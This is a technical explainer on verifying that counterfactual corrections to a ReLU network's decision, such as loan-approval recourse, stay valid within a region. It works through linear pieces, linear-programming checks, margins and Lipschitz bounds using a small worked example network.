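# Verified and stable corrections: certifying that a neural network's explanation will flip its decision

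## What it means for a correction to be verified and stable

When a neural network rejects a loan application, a correction tells the applicant what to change so that the network will accept it. Many researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, or recourse. In *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*, Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) describe a mortgage applicant who is told that a debt-to-income ratio 10% lower would have won approval. Six months later the applicant returns with a ratio 11% lower, and the bank refuses again because the reduction is not exactly 10%.

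The case is invented, but ordinary training does nothing to rule it out. These networks compute a score that changes continuously with the input, so any input that scores above the threshold has a neighbourhood that the network also accepts. That neighbourhood can be far too small to be useful. A certificate proves that it is at least as large as stated. In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case, in which an applicant is told that an income of £55,000 would suffice, earns £55,100 and is still rejected. They note that the applicant may begin to doubt that the advice described the model at all.

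### Scores, units and linear pieces

A classifier assigns a class to a list of numbers, called features. The mortgage network of Zhang and colleagues takes 21 features, passes them through five layers of 200 units each, and produces two outputs, one for each decision. Subtracting one from the other gives a score g(x). The network accepts the input x when g(x) is above 0 and rejects it otherwise.

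Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is on when this result is positive and off when it is not. An input's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, the score is an affine function of the features (a weighted sum plus a constant), because each unit that is on outputs its result unchanged and each unit that is off outputs 0.

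The inputs that share a pattern are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit, so they form a convex polyhedron, called a linear piece of the network. The pieces together fill the input space (Gaines and Bi, 2026, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*), and the score's slope changes only where pieces meet. A network with n units has at most 2^n patterns, but many patterns require contradictory inequalities, so no input has them (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*). For the mortgage network's 1,000 units, the upper bound is 2^1000.

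A network with two features and two units is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the example from here on:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g = 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5

For an applicant at (0.2, 0.4), the sum inside h1 is −0.4 and the sum inside h2 is −0.2, so both units are off, the score is −0.5, and the network rejects the applicant. Two units allow four on/off patterns, and all four occur in this network.

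| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Score g | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | −0.5 | none |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + x2 − 0.5 | none |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 | those with x1 + x2 > 1.25 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 | those with x1 + 3·x2 > 2.5 |

Only the two patterns with h1 on contain accepted inputs, because h1 is the only term that can raise the score. The applicant starts in the piece where the score is constant, so small changes don't affect the score, and a search that follows its slope has no direction to follow.

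### Measuring how far an input moves

Suppose someone suggests that the applicant move to (0.5, 0.8), which raises x1 by 0.3 and x2 by 0.4. The size of this change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 0.7. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. In two dimensions, the inputs within a fixed distance of a point form a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

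Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) point out a practical advantage of the square, or box when there are more features, in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*. Each feature gets its own interval, and the person can choose a value from each interval independently. Advice then takes a form such as "a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200".

Features come in different units, so a radius has to be scaled to each one. Zhang and colleagues set a separate radius for each numeric feature that the mortgage applicant could change: 25 points of credit score, 0.025 on the debt-to-income ratio, 0.025 on the loan-to-value ratio and half a percentage point of interest. If a guarantee had covered 0.025 on either side of the suggested ratio, the applicant who overshot it by one per cent would still have been approved, whether that means one per cent of the ratio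 or one percentage point.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Write x′ for the corrected input. The weakest claim one can make about it concerns that point alone:

g(x′) > 0.

Running the network once shows whether the suggestion works. At (0.5, 0.8) the first unit gives 0.3, the second gives 0, and the score is 0.1, so it does. This check takes little compute, but suggestions from commonly used methods do not always pass it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tested three of these methods on small ReLU networks trained on 21 tabular datasets and ran every suggested point back through the network. The tool DiCE produced a working point in all 3,755 cases. An older optimisation-based method by Wachter and colleagues produced one in 3,357 cases, or 89%.

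A correction is stable when the decision also holds all around the suggested point:

for every z with ‖z − x′‖ ≤ e, g(z) > 0.

A claim that a correction is e-stable must specify the norm as well as the radius e. For example, the correction at (0.5, 0.8) is 0.04-stable under L1 but not under L-infinity. Under L1, x1 + x2 is at least 1.26 throughout the diamond and x1 stays below x2, so the third row of the table gives a score of at least 0.02. Under L-infinity, both features can drop by 0.04 at once, to (0.46, 0.76), where the score is −0.06 and the input is rejected. This single violating input is enough to refute the claim that the correction is 0.04-stable under L-infinity.

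The remaining claim drops the ball and lets the promise cover any set R that someone can describe:

for every z in R, g(z) > 0.

A region is verified once this statement has been proved. Zhang and colleagues use the term "symbolic correction" for a connected set of corrections written as a list of linear constraints. One of their mortgage examples is a triangle in the plane of debt-to-income ratio and interest rate. The applicant can see from its constraints how the two quantities trade off, which a single point cannot show.

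Every point in a verified region is accepted, but if the region is a thin triangle, every point is also close to an edge. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call a symbolic correction e-stable only if its region contains the whole e-ball around some centre. In the example network, the box with x1 between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.8 and 0.9 is verified because x1 stays below x2 throughout, the sum x1 + x2 is at least 1.3, and the score is at least 0.1. Its centre (0.55, 0.85) is 0.05-stable under L-infinity. Its corner (0.5, 0.8) is the point that just failed at 0.04. The corner requires the smallest change of any point in the box, but an applicant who hears only about it has the least room for error.

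The words "for every" are essential here. A weaker guarantee, common in the literature, is that the correction will work with high probability under random noise. In a survey, Jiang and colleagues listed nine methods, as of early 2024, for what they call noisy execution, where a person carries out the advice imprecisely. Two gave a deterministic guarantee, three a probabilistic one, one a guarantee for linear models only, and three none. They distinguish noisy execution from robustness to retraining, to a choice among several equally good models, and to small changes in the original input. The word "robust" can mean any of these, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use it for both small perturbations and model updates. Here, "stable" refers only to changes in the corrected input, with the network unchanged.

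### Why testing points proves nothing

Testing the extreme points of a region is not enough to verify it, because the network may still reject points between them. For example, a ReLU network with one input feature can compute the score g(x) = |x − 1| − 0.2, since |x − 1| equals ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x). The score is 0.3 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so both ends of the interval pass. But at x = 1 the score is −0.2, and the network rejects every point between 0.8 and 1.2, which is two fifths of the interval.

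Checking the corners is enough inside a single linear piece, where the score is affine. It is also enough in the two-feature example above, because the accepted inputs form a convex set consisting of exactly the points with x1 + x2 > 1.25 and x1 + 3·x2 > 2.5. But one has to know that the corners suffice before relying on them, and nobody knows this for a trained network of any substantial size.

Zhang and colleagues considered testing corrections on a grid of points but decided against it, because inputs the network rejects can lie between two neighbouring grid points that both pass. A grid can also require too many samples. One of their networks judges drawings, and its corrections change up to 20 features at once, so even three values per feature would require more than three billion samples. Testing can refute a claim about a region and is a sensible first step, but proving the claim requires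 an argument that covers all the points between the samples.

### Guarantees that the decision will stay the same

Much of the work on verified explanations proves which changes leave a decision the same, which is close to the opposite of what a refused applicant wants. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute sets of features that fix the decision. If these features stay the same and the others vary within a set distance, the network provably returns the same class. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, distinguish "if only" explanations, in which a change would flip the outcome, from "even if" explanations, in which the outcome survives the change. Their own guarantees are "even if" guarantees, and can be used, for example, to show that a network will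 not mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign when certain pixels vary.

Ignatiev and colleagues use a rule on three yes-or-no features to distinguish the possibilities. It gives class 1 when x3 is 1, or when x1 and x2 are both 1, so the input (1, 0, 0) gets class 0.

- Keeping x2 and x3 at 0 guarantees class 0 for every value of x1. This is an abductive explanation, and it accounts for the refusal without offering a way out of it.
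- Freeing x2 alone makes class 1 possible, because there exists a value of x2 that produces it. This is a contrastive explanation.
- Setting x2 to 1 and keeping x1 at 1 guarantees class 1 for every value of x3. Ignatiev and colleagues call this a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, and it is a verified correction in the sense used here.

Within its region, though, some features may take any value, while the changed features and the ones that support them must match their specified values exactly. On the ReLU networks in their experiments, an explanation changed 2.1 features on average and fixed another 20.6. This kind of flexibility would not help the mortgage applicant, because the debt-to-income ratio is the feature that changed, so the guarantee would not cover a reduction of 11%.

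### Sound and complete

Verifiers are programs that try to prove claims of the form "for every z in R". De Palma and colleagues define a verifier as a function with three possible results: a proof, a violating input, or an inconclusive outcome. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A sound verifier may still return an inconclusive result. According to *FAME* (2026), this usually happens because many verifiers replace the network's exact outputs with looser bounds, which can be too loose to prove a true claim. Even a verifier that is complete in theory loses that property once its user sets a time limit.

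An unsound tool is much worse than an incomplete one, because it issues false certificates, whereas an incomplete tool only withholds certificates that the applicant could have had. The field's annual contest scores tools accordingly. A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

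Zhang and colleagues describe their search for corrections, which grows a region outward from one working point, as sound but neither optimal nor complete. It found stable symbolic corrections for 85 of 100 rejected mortgage applications. For the other 15, it either discarded what it found as unstable or never found a working point to start from. Because the search is incomplete, those applicants may still have had stable corrections.

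### What a full claim has to name

For readers to be able to check a claim that a correction is certified, the claim must identify the version of the model, because a proof concerns one network with one set of weights. Retraining produces a different network, and guarantees that survive it need methods of their own. The claim must also identify the file format. *VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), sets out a standard language for verification queries in which the user declares the number type of every input and output. They stress that a record of any verification task should include the versions of both the query language and the model format, which current practice sometimes omits.

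A stability claim must also state which features may change. Zhang and colleagues let five of the 21 mortgage features vary, two at a time, and their stability condition holds all the others fixed. An applicant who follows such advice on debt and interest, but whose credit score has meanwhile changed by a point, is outside the region. The claim must also specify the region's centre, shape and radius, along with the norm and any scaling of the features.

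Finally, the claim depends on the decision threshold, which is easy to forget because it is often set outside the network. Maragno and colleagues include it in the condition as a number τ that the classifier's output must reach at every point of the region. A lender who becomes more cautious and raises τ changes the claim, even though the network's weights stay the same. For the example network, a complete statement is that, with the weights given above, exact arithmetic, and both features free to change, every input within L-infinity distance 0.05 of (0.55, 0.85) scores above 0. The same statement with a threshold of 0.15 would be false, because the corner at (0.5, 0.8) scores only 0.1.

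## Checking one linear piece of the network with linear programming

A claim that a network accepts every input in a box covers infinitely many inputs. Within a single linear piece, the network is one affine function and the part of the box in that piece has flat sides, so a linear program (LP) can check the claim there. An LP finds the lowest or highest value of a linear function under linear constraints, or determines whether any point satisfies the constraints. Solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the LP, as *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, and efficient commercial solvers such as Gurobi are available.

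### Fixing the activation pattern

Take a network with m hidden layers. Layer k multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector of constants bₖ, and applies ReLU to each entry. Write sₖ for the sums before ReLU and zₖ for the outputs after it, starting from z₀ = x:

sₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ

zₖ = ReLU(sₖ)

The score is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs plus a constant, g(x) = w·zₘ + c. Every step except ReLU is affine.

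Now choose an activation pattern, and let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by Dₖ keeps the sums of the units that are on and replaces the others with 0, which is what ReLU does to any input with this pattern. So zₖ = Dₖ sₖ, and substituting one layer into the next makes every sum an affine function of the original input:

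sₖ = Vₖ x + vₖ

V₁ = W₁ and v₁ = b₁

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ Vₖ and vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ vₖ + bₖ₊₁

The score becomes g(x) = w·Dₘ(Vₘ x + vₘ) + c. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) reports that computing these matrices for a given input takes only slightly more work than running the network on it.

The formula is correct only for inputs that have the chosen pattern, so each unit's sum must also satisfy an inequality. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove layer by layer that these inequalities select exactly the inputs with that pattern. The first layer's sums do not depend on any pattern, so its inequalities are correct as they stand. Where they hold, the first layer's real outputs equal D₁s₁, so the formula for the second layer's sums is correct too. The same argument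 applies to each later layer.

The worked example has inputs x and y and two hidden layers. One first-layer unit computes ReLU(x), and one second-layer unit has the sum y − x when the first-layer unit is on and y when it is off. The border between the second-layer unit's on and off states therefore follows the line y = x where x is positive and the line y = 0 elsewhere. A unit in a deep network can have a border with many such bends, but the border is straight within any one linear piece of the layers below it.

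### Activation, class and feature constraints

Zhang and colleagues describe the corrections available in one linear piece with three groups of constraints.

Activation constraints keep the input inside the piece. There is one for each hidden unit, so the mortgage network has 1,000. Many are usually redundant because other constraints already imply them.

The class constraint requires the affine score to be above 0. With more than two classes, the desired class must score higher than each of the others, which takes one inequality per comparison.

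Feature constraints keep a feature at its present value if the person cannot change it. When Zhang and colleagues let two of the 21 mortgage features vary, the other 19 become constants. Each inequality then describes one side of a line, so the corrections within the piece form a convex polygon.

Networks usually receive a categorical feature such as property type as a set of inputs, one per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. An LP could set two of these inputs to 0.4 and 0.6, which matches no real property type. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by trying each category in turn and holding it fixed while they search.

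In the example network, take the pattern with h1 on and h2 off, where the score is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5. With both features free to change, the constraints are:

x1 + x2 ≥ 1 (h1 is on)

x1 ≤ x2 (h2 is off)

x1 + x2 > 1.25 (the network accepts)

The class constraint makes the first inequality redundant here. If the applicant at (0.2, 0.4) can change only x2, we add the feature constraint x1 = 0.2, and the constraints reduce to x2 > 1.05.

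The first inequality uses "at least 1", although h1 is on only above 1, because LP solvers work with constraints that include their borders. Neighbouring pieces therefore share their border points. This causes no errors because the score is continuous, so the two pieces' formulas agree there.

Without the activation constraints, the linear program can accept points where the formula gives the wrong score. If x1 ≤ x2 is dropped, the point (0.9, 0.4) satisfies all the other constraints, and the formula predicts a score of 0.1. But h2 is on at that point, so the true score is −0.4. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports the same failure in three ImageNet image classifiers. The corrections came from the affine formula at the original image, with limits on the pixels but no constraints to keep the units in their original states. None of the 54 solutions stayed in the piece where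 the formula applied.

### Some accepted input or every input

Given all three groups of constraints, a solver either returns a point that satisfies them or reports that they are infeasible, meaning that no such point exists. A returned point proves that the piece contains at least one accepted input, but it does not certify that nearby points are also accepted. For instance, in the box of radius 0.04 around (0.5, 0.8), the LP can return the centre, which scores 0.1, although the network rejects the corner at (0.46, 0.76).

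To certify a region R inside the piece, one reverses the class constraint and asks for a point that is in R and has a score of 0 or less. If that is infeasible, R contains no rejected input. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, defines verification in this way: a network is safe on a set of inputs exactly when the search for a counterexample has no solution. The two searches together give four possible outcomes:

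| "In R and accepted" | "In R and rejected" | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| feasible | infeasible | the network accepts every input in R |
| feasible | feasible | the network accepts some inputs in R and rejects others |
| infeasible | feasible | the network rejects every input in R |
| infeasible | infeasible | R is empty |

If a mistyped bound puts a feature's lower limit above its upper limit, R is empty. The search for a rejected input then comes back infeasible, and the resulting certificate is valid but covers no inputs. Checking that the suggested correction belongs to R catches this mistake.

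Minimising the score over R answers the same question. A positive minimum proves the claim and shows how close the region comes to rejection. If the minimum is 0 or less, the point where it occurs is a violating input.

The difference between a claim about every input and a claim about some input also matters for features that take only whole numbers, such as credit scores. If the network accepts every real number between 690 and 740, it accepts every whole number in that range, so a certificate is still valid if the check treats the score as continuous. But the check can fail to certify a range in which every whole-number score is accepted, because the only violation might be at 702.4. In a search for a single accepted input, the solver might return 702.4, a score no applicant can have.

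An LP cannot express strict inequalities, so it can encode rejection (a score of 0 or less) exactly, but not acceptance (a score above 0). *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) treats the search for the nearest correction within one piece as a convex optimisation problem, which is an LP under the L-infinity norm. If acceptance is written as "at least 0", the nearest point to the applicant at (0.2, 0.4) in the piece with h1 on and h2 off is (0.525, 0.725), which the network rejects because its score is exactly 0. In practice, the score is therefore required to exceed 0 by a small margin. Ignatiev and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in their solver when they tested for a change of class.

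### Certifying two boxes

Suppose the applicant leaves x1 at 0.2, raises x2 to 1.16, and wants the correction guaranteed for errors of up to 0.05 in each feature. The box then has x1 between 0.15 and 0.25 and x2 between 1.11 and 1.21. Throughout the box, the sum inside h1 is at least 0.26 and the sum inside h2 is at most −0.86, so the whole box lies in the linear piece where h1 is on and h2 is off.

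The score there is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5, which is lowest when both features are at their lower limits. At that point, (0.15, 1.11), the score is 0.02, so the network accepts every input in the box. Searching for a rejected input gives the same answer, because rejection requires x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 but the lower limits give x1 + x2 ≥ 1.26. Solvers can report the multipliers that combine the constraints into such a contradiction, and a separate program can then check them.

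Another way to show that a box lies in one linear piece is to run the network at every corner and compare the activation patterns as well as the decisions. Linear pieces are convex, so if all the corners have the same pattern, every point in the box has it too. This check is practical only for a few features, because a box in 20 features has more than a million corners. With more features, one can instead bound each unit's sum over the box, one layer at a time.

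The line x1 = x2 runs through the centre of the box of radius 0.05 around (0.7, 0.7), so h2 is on in one half of the box and off in the other. The box therefore spans more than one linear piece, and certifying it takes a separate LP for each activation pattern. Each LP minimises its pattern's score formula over the part of the box where that pattern holds.

| h1 | h2 | Constraints added to the box | Result |
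|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | infeasible |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | infeasible |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | minimum score 0.1 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | minimum score 0.1 |

Both features are at least 0.65 in this box, so their sum is at least 1.3 and h1 cannot be off. The two remaining programs both reach their minimum at (0.65, 0.65), which is on the border between the pieces. Every input has one of the four patterns, so the four results prove that the network accepts the whole box.

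Skipping a pattern can produce a false certificate. Suppose the box is taller, with x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.55 and 1.05. At its centre, (0.75, 0.8), h1 is on and h2 is off, and the minimum score over the part of the box with this pattern is 0.3. In the other part, where x1 exceeds x2, the network rejects the corner at (0.7, 0.55) with a score of −0.15.

### Earlier work on robustness

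Researchers used LPs on linear pieces to study misclassified images before they applied them to corrections. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wanted to know how little an image has to change, in L-infinity distance, before a network labels it differently. A search over every combination of on and off units is intractable, so they ran the network on the original image and kept each unit in the state it had there. Only linear constraints remained, and an LP could find the nearest differently labelled image in that piece. (Anyone implementing the method from the paper should know that its displayed formula for this step swaps the outputs of the on and off states.)

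Solving the linear program with all its constraints took more than two minutes per image. Bastani and colleagues therefore dropped the inequalities and solved the smaller problem, then added back any inequalities the solution violated and solved again, repeating until the solution violated none. That solution is also optimal for the full problem. This reduced the time to about 1.5 seconds for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

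On that network, the method found a differently labelled image within 20 brightness levels (on a 0 to 255 scale) for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for an earlier search method. But the LP searches only one linear piece and misses any closer images in other pieces, so it can overstate a network's robustness but never understate it.

Searching a single piece is less of a problem for someone who needs a correction, because any accepted point it finds will work, even if a closer one exists elsewhere. But the piece must contain an accepted point. The applicant at (0.2, 0.4) starts in a piece where the score is −0.5 throughout, so an LP restricted to that piece finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues first find a working correction by following the network's gradient, then build the constraints from the activation pattern at that point.

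*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey with teaching code for each method, classifies the method of Bastani and colleagues as sound but incomplete. According to the survey's description, the code reports that a property holds when the nearest violation in the centre's piece lies outside the box. This justifies a certificate only if the whole box lies in that piece. For the taller box above, the certificate would be wrong, because the nearest rejected input in the centre's piece is at (0.6, 0.65), outside the box, but the network rejects a corner of the box that belongs to another piece.

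### Easy programs, many patterns

Each LP takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues report that an LP for the mortgage network typically takes about 1 millisecond to solve, compared with about 60 milliseconds to set up through the solver's Python interface. For their drawing network, which has 4,096 units and up to 20 features changing at once, solving took about 7 milliseconds.

A network with only 50 units has 2^50 patterns, so solving one linear program for each would take more than 35,000 years, even at 1 millisecond per program.

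But most patterns are empty, and the number that occur depends heavily on how many features can vary. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists all the linear pieces of a network within a bounded set of inputs, and used it to prove that controlled systems, such as a pendulum with a neural controller, settle at their resting point. A network with 640 units but a single input had 236 pieces. An aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units and five inputs had 39,835, which the tool listed in 8 seconds on a 64-core processor. Another network, with 512 units and eight inputs, had 6.37 million pieces and took almost 16 minutes.

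For networks with random weights, they cite an estimate that the expected number of pieces grows like n^p/p!, where n is the number of units and p is the number of inputs. A mortgage applicant who changes two features moves within a plane, so p is 2, and for 1,000 units the estimate is about 500,000 pieces. Trained networks may not follow this estimate, but it suggests why limiting the number of changeable features helps so much. A small box within the plane also overlaps only some of its pieces.

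A single LP can rule out many patterns at once. The algorithm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) divides the input space by the first layer's patterns, uses an LP to test whether each piece has any interior, and subdivides only the pieces that do by the next layer's patterns. Discarding a piece therefore rules out all its possible subdivisions. In the box around (0.7, 0.7), one LP showing that h1 cannot be off would have ruled out two of the four patterns.

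Checking a network this way can still be slow in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's linear pieces is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of counting problems that experts believe have none. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's output is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else in a given polytope, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty lies in finding the pieces. If someone supplies the corners of all the pieces, the problem becomes easy, because it is enough to evaluate the network at each corner.

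Finding a good point can require checking far fewer pieces than proving a claim about all points. Croce and Hein looked for the smallest change that would make a network misread a handwritten digit, checking at most 1,531 randomly chosen pieces per image. On two small networks and 50 images, they found the smallest possible change every time. They could confirm this only because a separate exact method, which accounts for all the patterns, had already computed the answers. Checking only a sample of pieces cannot certify a region, because any unchecked piece that overlaps the region could contain a rejected input.

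## How much margin to require

A linear program that looks for the smallest correction returns a point at the edge of acceptance, even with a perfect solver. If a correction scores above 0, a point slightly closer to the applicant's original input also scores above 0, because the score is continuous, so the first correction was not the smallest.

The same argument applies to every accepted point, so there is no smallest correction. If the applicant at (0.2, 0.4) can change only x2, the network accepts x2 = 1.06, 1.051 and 1.0501, but not 1.05. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note that in practice people get around this by adding the boundary to the set they search. The search then returns a boundary point, here x2 = 1.05, which is highly sensitive to slight changes.

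A usable correction therefore has to lie some way past the boundary, and that distance can be measured in two ways. The radius is how far the corrected input may move, in units of the features, without undoing the flip. The output margin is how far the score lies above the threshold. At (0.2, 1.06) the decision flips with an output margin of 0.02, but the applicant cannot tell from this number alone how much error is safe, because that also depends on how fast the score falls as the features change.

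### Converting a radius into a score

Inside one linear piece the score is g(z) = a·z + c, where the gradient a lists the slope for each feature. If the applicant lands at x′ + d instead of x′, the score changes by a·d. Among all errors d of size at most e, the worst one lowers the score by e·‖a‖\*. Here ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of a, defined as the largest value of a·v over all v of size at most 1. As long as the whole ball of radius e lies in the piece, the network accepts every input in it exactly when

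g(x′) > e·‖a‖\*.

Maragno and colleagues use this condition for linear classifiers, with "at least" in place of "above" because their classifiers accept a score equal to the threshold.

The dual norm depends on how one measures the error. At (0.2, 1.06) both slopes are 2 and the score is 0.02, which gives these limits:

| Norm for the error | Dual norm | Value for slopes (2, 2) | Radius must stay below |
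|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | sum of the absolute slopes (L1) | 4 | 0.005 |
| L2 | L2 | 2.83 | 0.0071 |
| L1 | largest absolute slope (L-infinity) | 2 | 0.01 |

Under L-infinity, both features can fall by e at once, so the score can fall by 4e. With e = 0.005, the worst corner is (0.195, 1.055), which scores 0. Rounding both features to two decimal places can change each by as much as 0.005.

The correction at (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.1 and slopes that are again (2, 2), so the formula gives a limit of 0.05 under L1 and 0.025 under L-infinity. This is why the correction was 0.04-stable under L1 but not under L-infinity.

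The ball must also stay inside the piece, which the same calculation can ensure. If a unit is on and its sum has slopes v, requiring the sum to be at least e·‖v‖\* at x′ keeps the unit on throughout the ball. The extra terms are constants, so the constraints remain linear. Under the L1 or L-infinity norm, a single linear program then finds the nearest correction whose whole ball lies in the piece.

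Maragno and colleagues tested this shortcut on decision trees, where each leaf is also a set of inputs described by linear inequalities. On a diabetes dataset, the shortcut was faster than their exact method, and its running time did not grow with the radius. But its corrections were further from the original input, increasingly so at larger radii, because the exact method lets a ball overlap several leaves.

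Requiring stability makes a correction larger. Suppose the applicant can change both features and wants an L-infinity radius of 0.05. The score must then exceed 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which moves the limiting point from (0.525, 0.725) to (0.575, 0.775). Each feature has to change by a further 0.05, so the extra L-infinity distance equals the radius.

Under L1, the total change rises from 0.65 to 0.75. This increase is twice the radius because the margin has to cover simultaneous errors in two features. With k features of equal slope, the extra L1 distance is k times the radius. Maragno et al. and Zhang et al. both use L1 for distance and L-infinity for stability (weighted, in the mortgage case) in their main experiments.

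### Margins across several linear pieces

When the ball crosses into another piece the slopes change, and the dual norm at x′ no longer settles the matter. A Lipschitz constant does. This is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and z,

|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L·‖x − z‖.

No input within distance e of x′ can then score below g(x′) − L·e, so the network accepts the whole ball whenever

g(x′) > L·e.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies this check, with the L2 norm, to the gap between the winning class and each of the others.

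For a ReLU network, the smallest valid L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all the linear pieces. If we measure the error in the L-infinity norm, the dual norm is L1. The example network has the gradients (0, 0), (−1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), whose L1 norms are 0, 2, 4 and 4, so L is 4.

At (0.7, 0.7), on the border between two pieces, the score is 0.3. The check certifies every radius below 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. This is also the true limit, because the corner at (0.625, 0.625) scores 0. Certifying the box of radius 0.05 around (0.7, 0.7) piece by piece took four linear programs, but once L is known, it takes one division.

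Nobody can list all the pieces of a large network to find the steepest one, so certifiers usually compute an upper bound on L from the weights. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive it layer by layer:

- Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most the matrix's operator norm.
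- Applying ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it adds nothing.
- The product of the layers' operator norms is therefore a valid L.

If the network has one output per class, they subtract one row of the last matrix from the other before taking its norm.

Under L-infinity, the operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the example network, this is 2 for the hidden layer and 3 for the output weights (2, −1), so L = 6. At (0.7, 0.7), the check now certifies only radii below 0.05, so it does not certify the box of radius 0.05.

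The bound is loose because the product combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. Lowering h1 as fast as possible requires both features to fall, but raising h2 as fast as possible requires x1 to rise.

Under L2, the bound for the same network is exact. The two norms are √2 and √5, and their product, 3.16, equals the length of the steepest gradient, (1, 3). The check therefore certifies radii up to the true limit of 0.095. In deeper networks, each layer can introduce an overestimate, and these overestimates multiply.

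Murray reports that the check takes milliseconds per input once L is known. The check is sound but not complete, so it makes sense to try it first and use slower methods only for corrections that fail it. L can be smaller if it only has to hold inside the region, but finding that smaller value requires knowing how steep the network can be there.

Underestimating L produces false certificates, while overestimating it only loses valid ones. Tobler and colleagues found a bug that caused underestimates in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely affects the true constant. The certifier then computed constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust within an L2 distance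 of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found misclassified images within that distance for 8,682 of the images it certified.

The choice of algorithm also matters because, under L2, programs can only approximate the operator norms. Power iteration, a common method, approaches them from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. Their certifier still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, but Murray's version does not.

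### Strict inequalities and stopping tolerances

Call μ the small positive margin that replaces the strict class inequality in a linear program:

g(x) ≥ μ

Setting μ slightly above e·‖a‖\* both handles the strict inequality and guarantees the radius, provided the ball stays inside the piece. A μ chosen only to handle the strict inequality guarantees a very small radius. In the example network, the margin of 0.0001 that Ignatiev and colleagues used would guarantee an L-infinity radius of just under 0.000025.

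A positive μ makes the search less complete. If the highest score in a piece lies between 0 and μ, the solver reports that the program is infeasible even though the piece contains accepted inputs. The search still never returns a rejected input.

Treating a tie as a win is much more serious. Tobler and colleagues also found that the certifier by Leino and colleagues issued a certificate at any radius for any output with the same value for every class. Someone with access to the weights could search for an input that produces such an output.

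The activation inequalities need no such margin, because the formulas of neighbouring pieces agree on the border they share.

Decision trees lack this property because their output jumps from one leaf to the next. Suppose a tree rejects incomes below £50,000 and accepts all others. If the rejecting leaf includes its border, an income of exactly £50,000 belongs to both leaves and gets two different answers. Maragno and colleagues therefore keep a small tolerance in the strict inequalities of their tree models.

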